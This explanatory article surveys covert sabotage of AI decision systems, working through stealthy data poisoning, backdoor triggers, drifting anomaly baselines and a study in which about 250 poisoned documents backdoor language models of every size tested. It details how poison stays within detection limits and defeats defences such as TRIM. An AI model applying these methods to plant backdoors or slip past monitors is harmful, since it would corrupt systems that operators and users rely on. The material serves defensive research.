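# Covert sabotage of AI decision systems, and why gradual degradation is harder to detect than outright failure

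## What can be corrupted in an automated decision system, and by whom

An automated decision system takes in data about a case and returns a decision with little or no human involvement. Banks use such systems to stop fraudulent payments, email providers to filter spam, and plant operators to detect faults in machinery. An attacker can target a system's availability or its integrity. An availability attack stops the system or makes it unusable, and the people who depend on it usually notice quickly. An integrity attack makes the system's data or decisions wrong while it keeps running. Covert sabotage is an integrity attack in which the attacker wants the damage to continue, so they keep it small enough, or limit it to few enough cases, that nobody looks for a cause.

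Suppose a bank's fraud screen handles 10,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and misses 10% of the frauds, or ten on an average day. An outright failure would raise that number to 100, while a saboteur who pushed the miss rate up to 12% would raise it only to 12. The bank knows for certain which payments were fraudulent, which engineers call the ground truth, only after customers complain and investigators finish their work, about 30 days after the payment. All these figures are invented, and real banks will differ.

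Outright failure costs the bank far more per day, but the bank discovers it on the first morning, because a screen that flags nothing leaves the fraud analysts with an empty queue. After the sabotage, the queue holds about 88 genuine frauds instead of 90, which is hard to notice because the number varies from day to day anyway. The detection delay, the time between the start of a change and the alarm, can be very long for a change that small.

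### From payment record to verdict

The screen's decision on a payment depends on data the bank collected long before. The bank stores a record of each payment, including the amount, time, payee and device, and labels the payment as fraud or legitimate once its investigators reach a conclusion. It also buys records from vendors, such as lists of suspect accounts. Customers add records by making payments and influence labels by disputing them. Vendors control the contents of the data they sell. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued jointly with the FBI and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, warns that third-party data may already be wrong when it arrives, by accident or malice, and that insiders may alter data afterward. Data poisoning is adding, changing or removing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker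 wants.

Next, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that convert a payment record into a fraud score, until the scores fit the labels. Because the model's rule comes from the records, whoever controls the records has some control over the rule, as NSA and its partners point out. An attacker can also target the training code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a supply-chain attack that manipulates the random choices a training program makes, lowering the model's accuracy on particular classes of cases. An auditor who checked every training record against its source would not detect this attack.

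Training produces a file of weights. The bank tests it on payments kept out of training, then copies it to the servers that handle live payments. A settings file on those servers holds the threshold, the score above which the screen blocks a payment. The code, weights, thresholds, settings and hardware make up the decision logic, and an attacker who can alter any of them doesn't need to tamper with the training data. For example, raising the threshold a little would increase the miss rate from 10% to 12%. Altering a model directly makes a change that persists in the system, according to *Manipulate AI Model*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit MITRE.

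A fraudster can make a payment score low, for example by splitting a large sum or using an account with a long clean history. This is called evasion, and it leaves the model unchanged. Another attacker might alter records in transit between the payment terminal and the model. This is false data injection, which means feeding a working system false measurements that pass its consistency checks. An attacker with access to the place where sensors collect data can also change what they pick up, so that the data is false before it reaches a computer. MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue (2020, now at version 2026.07) lists this as "Physical Environment Access".

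The system uses the score to block the payment, hold it for an analyst, or let it through. An attacker can tamper with this step too, for instance by adding accounts to a list of exempt customers, so that the system lets a fraudulent payment through even though the model scored it correctly. A month later, the confirmed frauds become labels for the next round of training. Any fraud that nobody reported is labeled as a legitimate payment, so errors from one round can enter the next. NSA and its partners therefore want operators to repeat verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model, and to guard that feedback as strictly as the original training data.

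The agencies also set out which data risks apply at each of six stages in a system's life, from planning to operation. They list malicious modification from data collection onward. They list drift, a change in the data or in the world that makes a model less accurate without anyone attacking it, only at the last two stages, deployment and operation. The bank would see its miss rate change during those two stages, when either drift or malicious modification could be the cause.

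### Same miss rate, different damage

The share of fraud that the bank's model misses can rise from 10% to 12% in more than one way. The model may have become slightly worse at detecting every kind of fraud, which is a general loss of accuracy. Or it may be just as good as before on most fraud but much worse on one kind, such as payments to a certain group of newly opened accounts. These are targeted errors. The overall figure can be the same in both cases, so to see the difference an analyst has to break the misses down by type of payment, and has to pick the right breakdown.

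A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, the attacker might poison the training data so that the model learns to pass any payment with a certain odd string in its reference field. The miss rate stays at 10% until somebody sends such a payment, and any test that doesn't include the string will also show 10%. The trigger need not look odd to a person. Vassilev and colleagues cite work on face recognition in which sunglasses and earrings served as triggers.

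The attacks also differ in what they require of the attacker. Mislabeling training examples is a crude way to lower overall accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues note that making a model useless this way may require poisoning a large percentage of the training set. Damaging the model's performance on one subpopulation requires a number of poisoned records proportional to the size of that subpopulation, and very little knowledge of the model. The narrower attacks are also harder to stop. Their taxonomy describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result for the subpopulation version.

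MITRE's *Poison AI Model* similarly distinguishes attackers who poison a model to cause "a general performance degradation" from those who confine the damage to targeted categories.

### The NIST and MITRE classifications

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment), by the attacker's goal, by what the attacker can control, and by how much the attacker knows. The goals are to break availability, to violate integrity, or to compromise privacy. For predictive systems such as a fraud screen, the classes that affect decisions are these:

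| Attack class | What the attacker controls | Effect | NIST's heading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Training records, often labels too | Lower accuracy on all cases | Availability |
| Clean-label poisoning | Training records but not their labels | General or targeted errors | Availability, integrity |
| Targeted poisoning | Training records | Errors on a few chosen cases | Integrity |
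| Backdoor poisoning (with a clean-label version) | Training records and live inputs | Errors when the trigger is present | Integrity |
| Model poisoning | Weights, or updates to them | Any of the effects above | Availability, integrity, supply chain |
| Evasion (with a black-box version) | Live inputs | An error on the altered input | Integrity |
| Energy-latency attack | Queries to the model | A slow or exhausted system | Availability |

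Privacy attacks extract training data or the model itself. They don't change decisions, but a stolen copy of the model makes other attacks easier. For generative systems, integrity attacks also include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads. In June 2025, NIST added a note to the report by Vassilev and colleagues about an error on the page where its index of attacks begins, so the body of the report is a safer source than the index.

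The first row of the table needs some care because NIST files general degradation under availability, even though a poisoned fraud screen that answers every payment on time is still available in the ordinary sense. The reason seems to be that the early attacks of this kind, on spam filters and generators of worm signatures, made the model so bad that nobody could use it. "Integrity attack" is the better name when the system stays in use and gives worse answers. The classification matters because Vassilev and colleagues say that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning, since it causes a large degradation. That argument is sensible for a screen that has stopped working, but it doesn't show that the metrics would reveal a change from missing ten frauds a day to missing twelve.

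NIST's scheme covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. It includes tampering with the source code of the learning algorithm, but probably not logging in with a stolen password and editing the threshold, even though the bank loses the same two payments a day.

MITRE starts from what adversaries do, as does its older catalogue of ordinary network intrusions. It notes under the heading "Impact" that business processes "can look fine" after an adversary has altered them. Two techniques under this heading concern erosion. In *Erode AI Model Integrity*, adversaries degrade a model's performance with adversarial inputs, so that confidence in the system declines over time and the victim wastes money on repairs and on doing the work by hand. In *Erode Dataset Integrity*, adversaries poison or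 manipulate parts of a dataset so that it becomes less useful and less trusted, and users spend resources on correcting it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) announced what appears to be this second technique in September 2024 under the name "Erode Database Integrity". MITRE separately lists "Denial of AI Service", in which a flood of requests degrades or shuts down the system.

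Both erosion entries describe harm that the victim notices, since confidence declines only if people see errors, and nobody pays to repair a system that seems to work. An attacker who wants the bank to abandon its fraud screen needs visible mistakes. MITRE's definitions fit that attacker much better than one who wants to keep stealing through the screen and needs the bank to go on trusting it. MITRE also grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and it grades the erosion of model integrity as realized. But a case has to come to light before anyone can grade it, so the grade is poor evidence of how often covert degradation happens.

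### Attackers and their reasons for staying quiet

An outsider with no account on the bank's systems can still get data into them. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, mainly argues that poisoning often requires no break-in, because the attacker can place corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it. Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious. They consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, although they too cite work showing that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models. The disagreement is mostly about where the training data comes from. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison a model that learns from scraped pages. The bank's screen learns from the bank's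 own payments, so an outsider has to make payments to influence it, which costs money and leaves a trail. Because the bank's investigators decide the labels, the outsider is also roughly limited to a clean-label attack, which is weaker, though false disputes would give the outsider some influence over the labels.

Suppliers have deeper access to the system. A vendor may provide data, a pre-trained model, a software library or the cloud servers used for training, and the bank can inspect only part of what it receives. An intruder in an honest supplier's network has the same access. The NSA and its partners point out that bad data can compromise the models trained on it and then any models built on those.

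An insider has the most direct access to labels, thresholds and weights, and perhaps to the monitoring as well. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system a white-box attacker, while a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and watch the results. An insider at the bank may also know how far the miss rate can move before someone investigates. Outsiders can partly make up for their limited access. MITRE describes adversaries who test an attack on an offline copy of the model, where the victim cannot see the trial runs.

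A state service differs from the others mainly in its patience and its ability to use their access, by recruiting an insider or breaking into a supplier. Hershkovitz stresses dormant poisoning, which stays inactive until a crisis or a chosen trigger activates it. He judges that many kinds of attacker could corrupt these systems, including states, criminals, corporate competitors and people with few resources, but his four leading cases are weaker evidence of who has done so covertly. One is a research study on dosing the drug warfarin, and another is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted so openly in 2016 that the company withdrew it within about a day.

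Attackers have different reasons for staying unnoticed. A fraud ring earns money from each fraudulent payment the bank's model misses, and loses that income when the bank retrains the model. An insider is one of only a few possible suspects, and once the bank recognises sabotage it will start by checking the access logs. A state service may want the weakness to still work on a particular day years later. For all of them, the total damage depends on the harm per day and the number of days before discovery, and greater daily harm tends to lead to earlier discovery. An attacker who gets two extra frauds a day past the model may gain more over a year than one who gets 100 through in a single morning.

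## Poisoned training data that leaves test scores intact

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need access to the running system. The victim trains, tests and installs the model, and the damage lasts until somebody retrains it on clean data. For the attack to stay covert, the bad records must pass any data screening and the finished model must pass its tests. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how both can happen.

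### One large error or six small ones

Suppose a plant predicts the temperature of a machine's bearing from the machine's load, and sends a mechanic when the bearing runs much warmer than predicted. The engineers record load and temperature as differences from their normal values. On average, the temperature rises by 0.8 degrees for each unit of load. Genuine readings scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 1.2 degrees, so about one in three differs from it by more than that. The plant is hypothetical, but the slope and scatter match a synthetic example in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026).

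The training set has eleven readings, one at each whole-number load from −5 to 5. To keep the arithmetic short, let all eleven honest readings fall exactly on the line. Linear regression picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the readings. Because the loads balance around zero, its slope is

slope = (sum of load × temperature) / (sum of load²) = 88 / 110 = 0.80

Changing the temperature recorded at load x by d degrees changes the slope by x × d / 110. A change at load 5 therefore affects the slope five times as much as the same change at load 1.

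The attacker wants the model to predict too much heat at high loads, so that a failing bearing looks normal. They could raise a single reading, the one at load 5, from 4.0 to 9.76 degrees. That adds 5 × 5.76 = 28.8 to the top of the fraction, and the slope becomes 116.8 / 110 = 1.06. But the altered reading is almost five standard deviations from where it should be, and anyone who plots the data will notice it. A program that drops the worst-fitting reading and fits the line again gets the slope back to exactly 0.80.

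Or the attacker could alter six readings by 1.2 degrees each, raising those at loads 3, 4 and 5 and lowering those at −3, −4 and −5. That adds (3 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 5) × 1.2, which is also 28.8, so the slope is again 1.06. This time no reading is more than one standard deviation from the original line. At load 5 the model now predicts 5.3 degrees above normal instead of 4.0, so a bearing running 1.3 degrees too hot matches the prediction.

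The cleaning program makes this second attack worse. The readings at loads 2 and −2, which the attacker never touched, are now the farthest from the new line. They are off by 0.52 degrees, while the altered readings are off by 0.41 at most. If the program drops the two worst-fitting readings, it removes these unaltered ones, and the slope rises from 1.06 to 1.08.

The drawback is that the attacker must alter six records instead of one, more than half of this tiny dataset. The share matters because every unaltered reading pulls the line back toward its original slope. If the plant had ten readings at each load, the same six changes would raise the slope only to 0.83, and the attacker would need to alter 60 of the 110 readings to reach 1.06.

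### What a test set misses

The plant will probably test its line on readings it kept out of training. If those come from the same sensors, the attacker has probably altered them too. Suppose the test set is another eleven readings with the same six changes. On these, the average squared error is 0.10 for the poisoned line and 0.79 for the correct line. On clean readings, the errors would be 0.69 and zero. An engineer who used this test to choose between the two lines would therefore choose the poisoned one.

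The bank's fraud screen has the same problem with its labels. If an insider marks one kind of fraud as legitimate, the held-out payments carry the same wrong labels as the training payments, so the test counts the model as correct when it classifies that kind of fraud as legitimate.

A clean test set would solve that problem, but it can still fail to reveal targeted errors because there are so few of them. Suppose the bank tests its screen on 100,000 correctly labeled payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and a model trained on clean data misses 100 of the frauds. Ten of the 1,000 frauds went through one type of newly opened account, and this model misses one of those ten. An attacker then poisons the training data so that the model misses all ten. Total misses rise from 100 to 109, which raises the miss rate from 10% to 10.9% and lowers accuracy over all payments by 0.009 percentage points.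 With 1,000 frauds in the test, chance alone typically moves the number of misses by nine or ten in either direction, so 109 would not look unusual.

An analyst who looked at that type of account separately would see ten misses out of ten. A backdoor would stay hidden even then, because no test payment contains the trigger.

Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular dataset for training language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government's healthcare research agency. The review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

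General language benchmarks can miss this damage because they measure whether a model can read, reason and write, and a model can do all of that while repeating a false claim about a drug. To find the damage, Alber and colleagues had to ask about the subjects they had poisoned, but a hospital that buys a model doesn't know which subjects those are. The New York hospital system NYU Langone quotes Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon who led the work there, as saying that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

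The team also built a filter that compares the model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. According to the same review, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This kind of check doesn't depend on the training data, so poisoned data can't corrupt it. But it needs a trustworthy record of the facts, and a fraud screen has no equivalent database showing which payments are legitimate.

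### How much damage the attacker gives up

The two attacks on the bearing model are extreme cases, and an attacker can choose anything in between. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues turned the choice into an optimization problem with a dial, α, that runs from 0 to 1. The attacker picks the poisoned points that make this as large as possible:

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

The damage is the model's average squared error on clean data. The risk of detection is the product of two error terms, measured from lines one standard deviation above and below the line fitted to clean data. For a single point, the risk falls to zero at one standard deviation from the fitted line, which is where the six altered bearing readings were. A point on the fitted line would do no harm, and a point far outside the other two lines would attract attention.

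They tested the attack on four public datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The training sets had between 253 and 9,868 records, with up to 45% of them poisoned. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence the victim used. Besides linear regression, they tested small neural networks on two of the datasets.

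Without any defence, attackers who put more weight on hiding (a lower α) did less damage to the model's accuracy. TRIM, a standard defence, repeatedly trains on the records that fit best and discards the rest. SEVER looks for records with an unusual influence on training, and Huber regression limits how much any large error can count. With α at 0.1, where the attacker cares mostly about hiding, most of these defences left the model with larger errors than having no defence. Some also increased the errors when attackers made no effort to hide, and helped only while the poison stayed below about 15% of the data.

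Part of that failure may come from how the experiment was set up. For the defences that discard records, the defender must choose in advance how many to discard, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set that number at 40% because they were testing such heavy poisoning. A defender who discards 40% of the data when 5% is bad will lose many good records, and the model will perform worse. But defenders rarely know the right number, so the problem is real even if the chosen setting partly determined its size in these experiments.

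The team also shuffled the records before splitting them into training and test sets. If they had split by date, they could not have told whether a model's errors came from the poison or from natural change in the data. An operator whose model gets worse has to work with data in date order, so they cannot use shuffling to separate the two causes.

Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a regression that returns a range with each prediction. The width of the range reflects both the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the fitted line. Poisoned records that follow a different pattern from the clean ones worsen the fit, which widens the range. BayesClean then discards records that fall too far from the predicted value, relative to the width of the range. It doesn't need an estimate of how many records are poisoned or a set of trusted data.

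BayesClean did about as well as its rivals when little of the data was poisoned and the attack was aggressive. It did better than most of them once poisoned points passed roughly 20–30% of the data, including against attackers who tried to avoid detection. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to keep poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it their exact number, while BayesClean still removed them at 30%.

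Whether this helps depends on the attacker. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that such high shares are realistic for sensors, because a plant often buys hundreds of identical devices from one supplier, all with the same flaws. An outsider who has to make real payments to influence the bank's data is unlikely to get near 20%. DUTI, a rival method that starts from a small set of records the defender already trusts, also did well on three of the four datasets. For many operators, checking a few hundred records by hand may be more worthwhile than using a cleverer filter.

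### Poisoning a system that plans

The bearing model makes one prediction at a time, but some systems chain predictions together. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts a robot's next state from its current state and an action. A planner uses it to simulate many sequences of actions, picks the sequence with the best predicted result, and carries out the first action. A small error in the simulator can therefore make the planner choose the wrong action, and the errors compound over several steps.

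In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked this kind of system in simulation. They started with a world model trained on a million clean transitions, each a record of a state, an action and the state that followed. The victim then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 new transitions, and the attacker could change the recorded outcome in at most 500 of them. The attacker searched for a slightly wrong world model that would lead the planner to act badly, then adjusted the recorded outcomes to push the victim's model toward it during training. A penalty kept the changes about as large as the clean model's ordinary prediction errors.

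Average performance fell in all twelve tasks, by 4% to 25%. Five of the tasks illustrate the range. The data mismatch is the average gap between the recorded outcomes and the clean model's predictions. The model error is the average gap between the deployed model's predictions and the actual outcomes. Both are relative to the size of the state.

| Task | Performance score, clean → poisoned | Data mismatch, clean → poisoned | Model error, clean → poisoned |
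| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid, walking | 868 → 775 | 0.090 → 0.090 | 0.092 → 0.110 |
| Dog, running | 637 → 478 | 0.051 → 0.052 | 0.052 → 0.064 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 → 806 | 0.028 → 0.034 | 0.026 → 0.036 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 → 1,641 | 0.080 → 0.081 | 0.080 → 0.171 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 → 1,479 | 0.046 → 0.051 | 0.033 → 0.064 |

The results vary a good deal between runs. In two of the twelve tasks, a control attack aimed at a randomly altered world model did more damage than the carefully designed attack. The difference was slight when the robot arm stacked cubes, but on the pushing task the control attack cut the score to 1,476, a loss more than twice as large as the designed attack caused.

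Hu and colleagues then used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to try to detect the poisoned data before training. The chart adds up small deviations until they cross a limit, so it should be well suited to detecting many small changes. The researchers added up the gaps between each recorded outcome and the clean model's prediction, and set the limit on clean data. On the pushing task, the chart flagged four of 50 poisoned recordings and three of 50 clean ones, which is hardly better than guessing. On the walking task, it flagged one of ten poisoned recordings and one of ten clean ones, too few to conclude much. When the researchers loosened the attack's penalty to allow larger changes on the pushing task, the chart flagged 20 of the 50 poisoned recordings.

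TRIM again made things worse. In a separate comparison on the walking task that used a stronger attack, the average score was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it, though both scores varied widely. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed honest transitions and kept the poisoned ones, as the cleaning program did with the bearing readings.

The detectors failed because they compared each record with a clean model's predictions, and the attack included a penalty designed to keep that comparison looking normal. Hu and colleagues don't rule out that a detector built with this attack in mind would do better. In most of the experiments, the attacker also had the large advantage of knowing the victim's model and its weights. The last column of the table shows that after deployment, the poisoned model's predictions were noticeably worse than the clean model's, and in the pushing task the error doubled.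 A monitor that compared predictions with outcomes during operation could have detected this, but only after the robot had started to act on the poisoned model.

### A share of the data or a number of documents

More people can carry out an attack if it requires altering fewer records. In the bearing example, only the share of altered readings mattered, and researchers had mostly assumed the same of language models. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, showed in 2024 that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data could plant several kinds of backdoor. If the required share were fixed, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more documents.

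*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), a ratio that earlier research had found to be efficient. Additional models at the two smaller sizes trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

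Training on the poisoned documents made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the increase in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the model's text is. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

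The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. The table compares them with what 0.1% would have required, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size | Training text, in tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
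| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The older figure of 0.1% was never really a minimum. Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the experiment couldn't distinguish whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or on their number. An attacker might also be able to poison 0.1% of a dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. But that would be a large operation, whereas one person could publish 250 documents.

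Further experiments gave the same result for other behaviours. In one, the researchers took a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, even as the share of poison varied from 0.1% to 5%. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The poisoned model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without the poison, and it still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

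One likely reason that clean data dilutes the bearing attack but not this one is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents. Every unaltered bearing reading contradicts the altered ones, but clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they include no examples of what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text. The attack on world models had no trigger, and it weakened but still had some effect when Hu and colleagues kept the number of poisoned transitions fixed and enlarged the rest of the fine-tuning data.

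The older view and the newer one may therefore both be right, for different attacks. An attacker who wants the bank's screen to miss slightly more of every kind of fraud probably has to poison more records as the dataset grows, while one who wants a hidden trigger may need only a fixed number, however many honest payments the bank collects. None of these studies tested a fraud screen, so applying their results from language models to payment records is a guess. If the bank retrains the screen on recent data, the attacker also gets a new chance each time.

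Clean data can weaken a backdoor if it comes after the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the language-switching model on clean text only, the trigger slowly became less reliable. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The earlier evidence they cite is mixed. Zhang's team found that gibberish backdoors lasted through later training, but only tested models of up to 7 billion parameters that had trained on less text than usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not planted them during pretraining.

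Gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and anyone who sees it will know that something is wrong. A saboteur would want something subtler, such as slightly more lenient judgement of one company's invoices. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned examples. They cite one attack that is closer to a decision system, in which Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples, during a later stage of training, to make a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

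The number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model above 13 billion parameters is unknown. From the smallest to the largest model in the study, the amount of clean text grew about twentyfold, and the required number of documents showed no sign of rising. If that continues, attacks on the largest models will become easier, because a larger collection of text offers more places to plant the same 250 documents, but this extrapolates from only four model sizes. The researchers also varied the amount of text per parameter only for the two smallest models, and only between half and double the usual amount, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on ten times the usual amount of text for its size.

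## Systems that relearn what is normal

The bank retrains its fraud screen every month, but some monitors update far more often, sometimes after every reading. An anomaly detector compares each new reading with a baseline, its record of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Because normal behaviour changes, many detectors rebuild the baseline from recent data. An attacker who supplies some of that data can move the baseline until an attack no longer raises an alarm.

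### Moving a baseline without an alarm

Suppose the bank keeps a baseline for each account, an average of the customer's payments that gives the most recent ones more weight. After each payment that passes without an alarm, the bank updates the baseline with the rule

b(t+1) = (1 − λ) b(t) + λ x(t)

Here b(t) is the baseline before payment t, x(t) is the size of the payment, and λ is the weight of the newest payment. The bank raises an alarm if x(t) differs from b(t) by more than a limit, τ. Let λ be 0.05 and τ be three standard deviations.

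The rule moves the baseline by λ times the difference between the payment and the baseline. A difference above τ triggers an alarm, so one payment can move the baseline by at most 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 standard deviations without triggering one. The number of moves is not limited, so an attacker who controls the account and keeps every payment at the limit can move the baseline by three standard deviations in 20 payments.

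If the customer's payments average $100 with a standard deviation of $20, the attacker's first payment can be $160, which raises the baseline to $103. The second can be $163, which raises it to $106. The twentieth is $217 and brings the baseline to $160, so the next can be $220, six standard deviations above the customer's real average. A system with its baseline fixed at $100 would have flagged the second payment.

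A more patient attacker could keep each payment $20 above the current baseline. If honest payments follow a bell curve, about one in six is at least that far above average, so no single payment looks odd. The baseline still rises by $60, but it takes 60 payments instead of 20.

This example keeps the standard deviation fixed at $20. If the bank also updated the variance with the same rule, the attack would go much faster, because each payment at the limit would raise the variance by 40%. After 20 such payments, the standard deviation would be about 29 times as large, and the alarm limit would have risen from $60 to about $1,700.

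### Why the baseline has to move

A fixed baseline stops this attack but raises false alarms when honest customers change their spending. Suppose a customer moves to a more expensive city and their average payment rises from $100 to $140. If the baseline stays at $100, about one in six of their payments will exceed the $160 limit and raise an alarm. The moving baseline closes half of the $40 gap after about 14 payments, provided the bank confirms the flagged payments as genuine and includes them in the average.

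Lowering λ doesn't solve the problem. With λ at 0.01, the attacker needs 100 payments instead of 20 to move the baseline by $60, but the baseline also takes about 69 honest payments instead of 14 to close half the gap. A covert attacker may be quite willing to wait, while the honest customer gets false alarms for five times as long.

Malware detection has the same problem in a worse form, because malware writers change their code on purpose. They often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise the code until nothing detects it, according to work cited in *Trident* (2026). A classifier trained once therefore gets gradually worse. The usual remedy is to have experts label new samples and retrain the classifier, which *Trident* describes as effective but slow and expensive.

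*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies: never retraining, retraining on a schedule, and retraining only when a detector finds that the data has changed. An attacker could probably exploit each in a different way. A model that is never retrained becomes outdated, and attackers have unlimited time to find its blind spots. Retraining keeps the model current but can let attackers influence what it learns. A schedule gives them a date by which their data must be in place, and if a detector triggers retraining, they can try to set it off or avoid detection.

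### The boiling-frog experiment

The best-known demonstration of a slow attack on a baseline comes from network security. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) examines a detector for Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The detector monitors traffic for sudden surges, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a victim with data.

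The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data varies most. Traffic on Abilene's links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions capture most of the normal variation. The detector raises an alarm when those four directions leave too much of a new reading unexplained.

Before flooding one route through the network, the attacker sends junk traffic along it in varying amounts, so that its traffic varies more than usual. When the operator next retrains the detector, PCA treats some of that variation as normal, and the later flood leaves a smaller remainder.

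| Junk traffic on the route | Duration | Share of floods missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 4% |
| 4% extra on average | One week | 8% |
| 10% extra on average | One week | 24% |
| Volume rising 5% from week to week | Three weeks | 50% |

The last row is the "boiling frog" attack, named after the folktale that a frog won't notice slowly heating water. The comparison with the one-week attacks isn't quite fair, because if the weekly increases compound, traffic ends up about 16% above its starting level, and the larger volume may cause some of the extra damage. But the same team reports in *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) that slow attacks can match the miss rates of fast ones with far less junk traffic, though they take longer.

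*ANTIDOTE* explains why weekly retraining doesn't remove the poisoned data. At the end of each week, the operator discards every reading that raised an alarm and trains a new detector from scratch on the rest. The attacker's junk traffic is light enough in the first week that much of it raises no alarm and stays in the training data. The new detector then allows slightly more variation on the route that carried this traffic, so heavier junk traffic can go undetected in the second week.

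Knowing more about the network helps the attacker. The attacker in the first three rows saw only the traffic entering at one site. Rubinstein and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and who raised the miss rate to 38% with 10% extra traffic and to over 90% with 30% extra. They consider that much knowledge unrealistic and expect that an operator would probably notice 30% extra traffic.

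*ANTIDOTE* tests its slow attacks on simulated traffic. The team had six months of real records from Abilene, but traffic patterns changed so much that the PCA detector performed inconsistently from week to week, so they generated weeks of traffic with no lasting change between them. They argue, reasonably, that a detector that fails under such easy conditions has a serious flaw. But the simulation is poor evidence of how many weeks an attack on a live network would take. The real records also support the other half of the dilemma, since a detector trained on one week sometimes worked poorly on the next.

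Their defence replaces the statistics that a few extreme readings can distort. Ordinary PCA finds directions with a large variance, which depends on squared distances, so one extreme reading counts heavily. The robust version uses the median absolute deviation, the middle value of the distances from the median. For the readings −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the last reading to 20 raises the standard deviation to 9.2 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. The team also used medians to set the alarm limit, with a distribution that allows for more extreme readings than a bell curve does.

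With moderate amounts of junk traffic, the original detector began to perform almost as badly as random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues report that the robust detector balanced missed floods and false alarms much better, and performed about as well as the original when nobody was poisoning the data. However, medians protect best against poison that stands out, and a slow attacker can use subtler poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that several robust regression methods did badly against poison designed to stay close to the clean data.

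Network coordinate systems, which assign each computer a position so that others can estimate the delay in reaching it, share this weakness with traffic monitoring. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) examined these systems in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*. Rejecting reports that look wrong doesn't protect such a system from an attacker whose reports always stay within the rejection limit.

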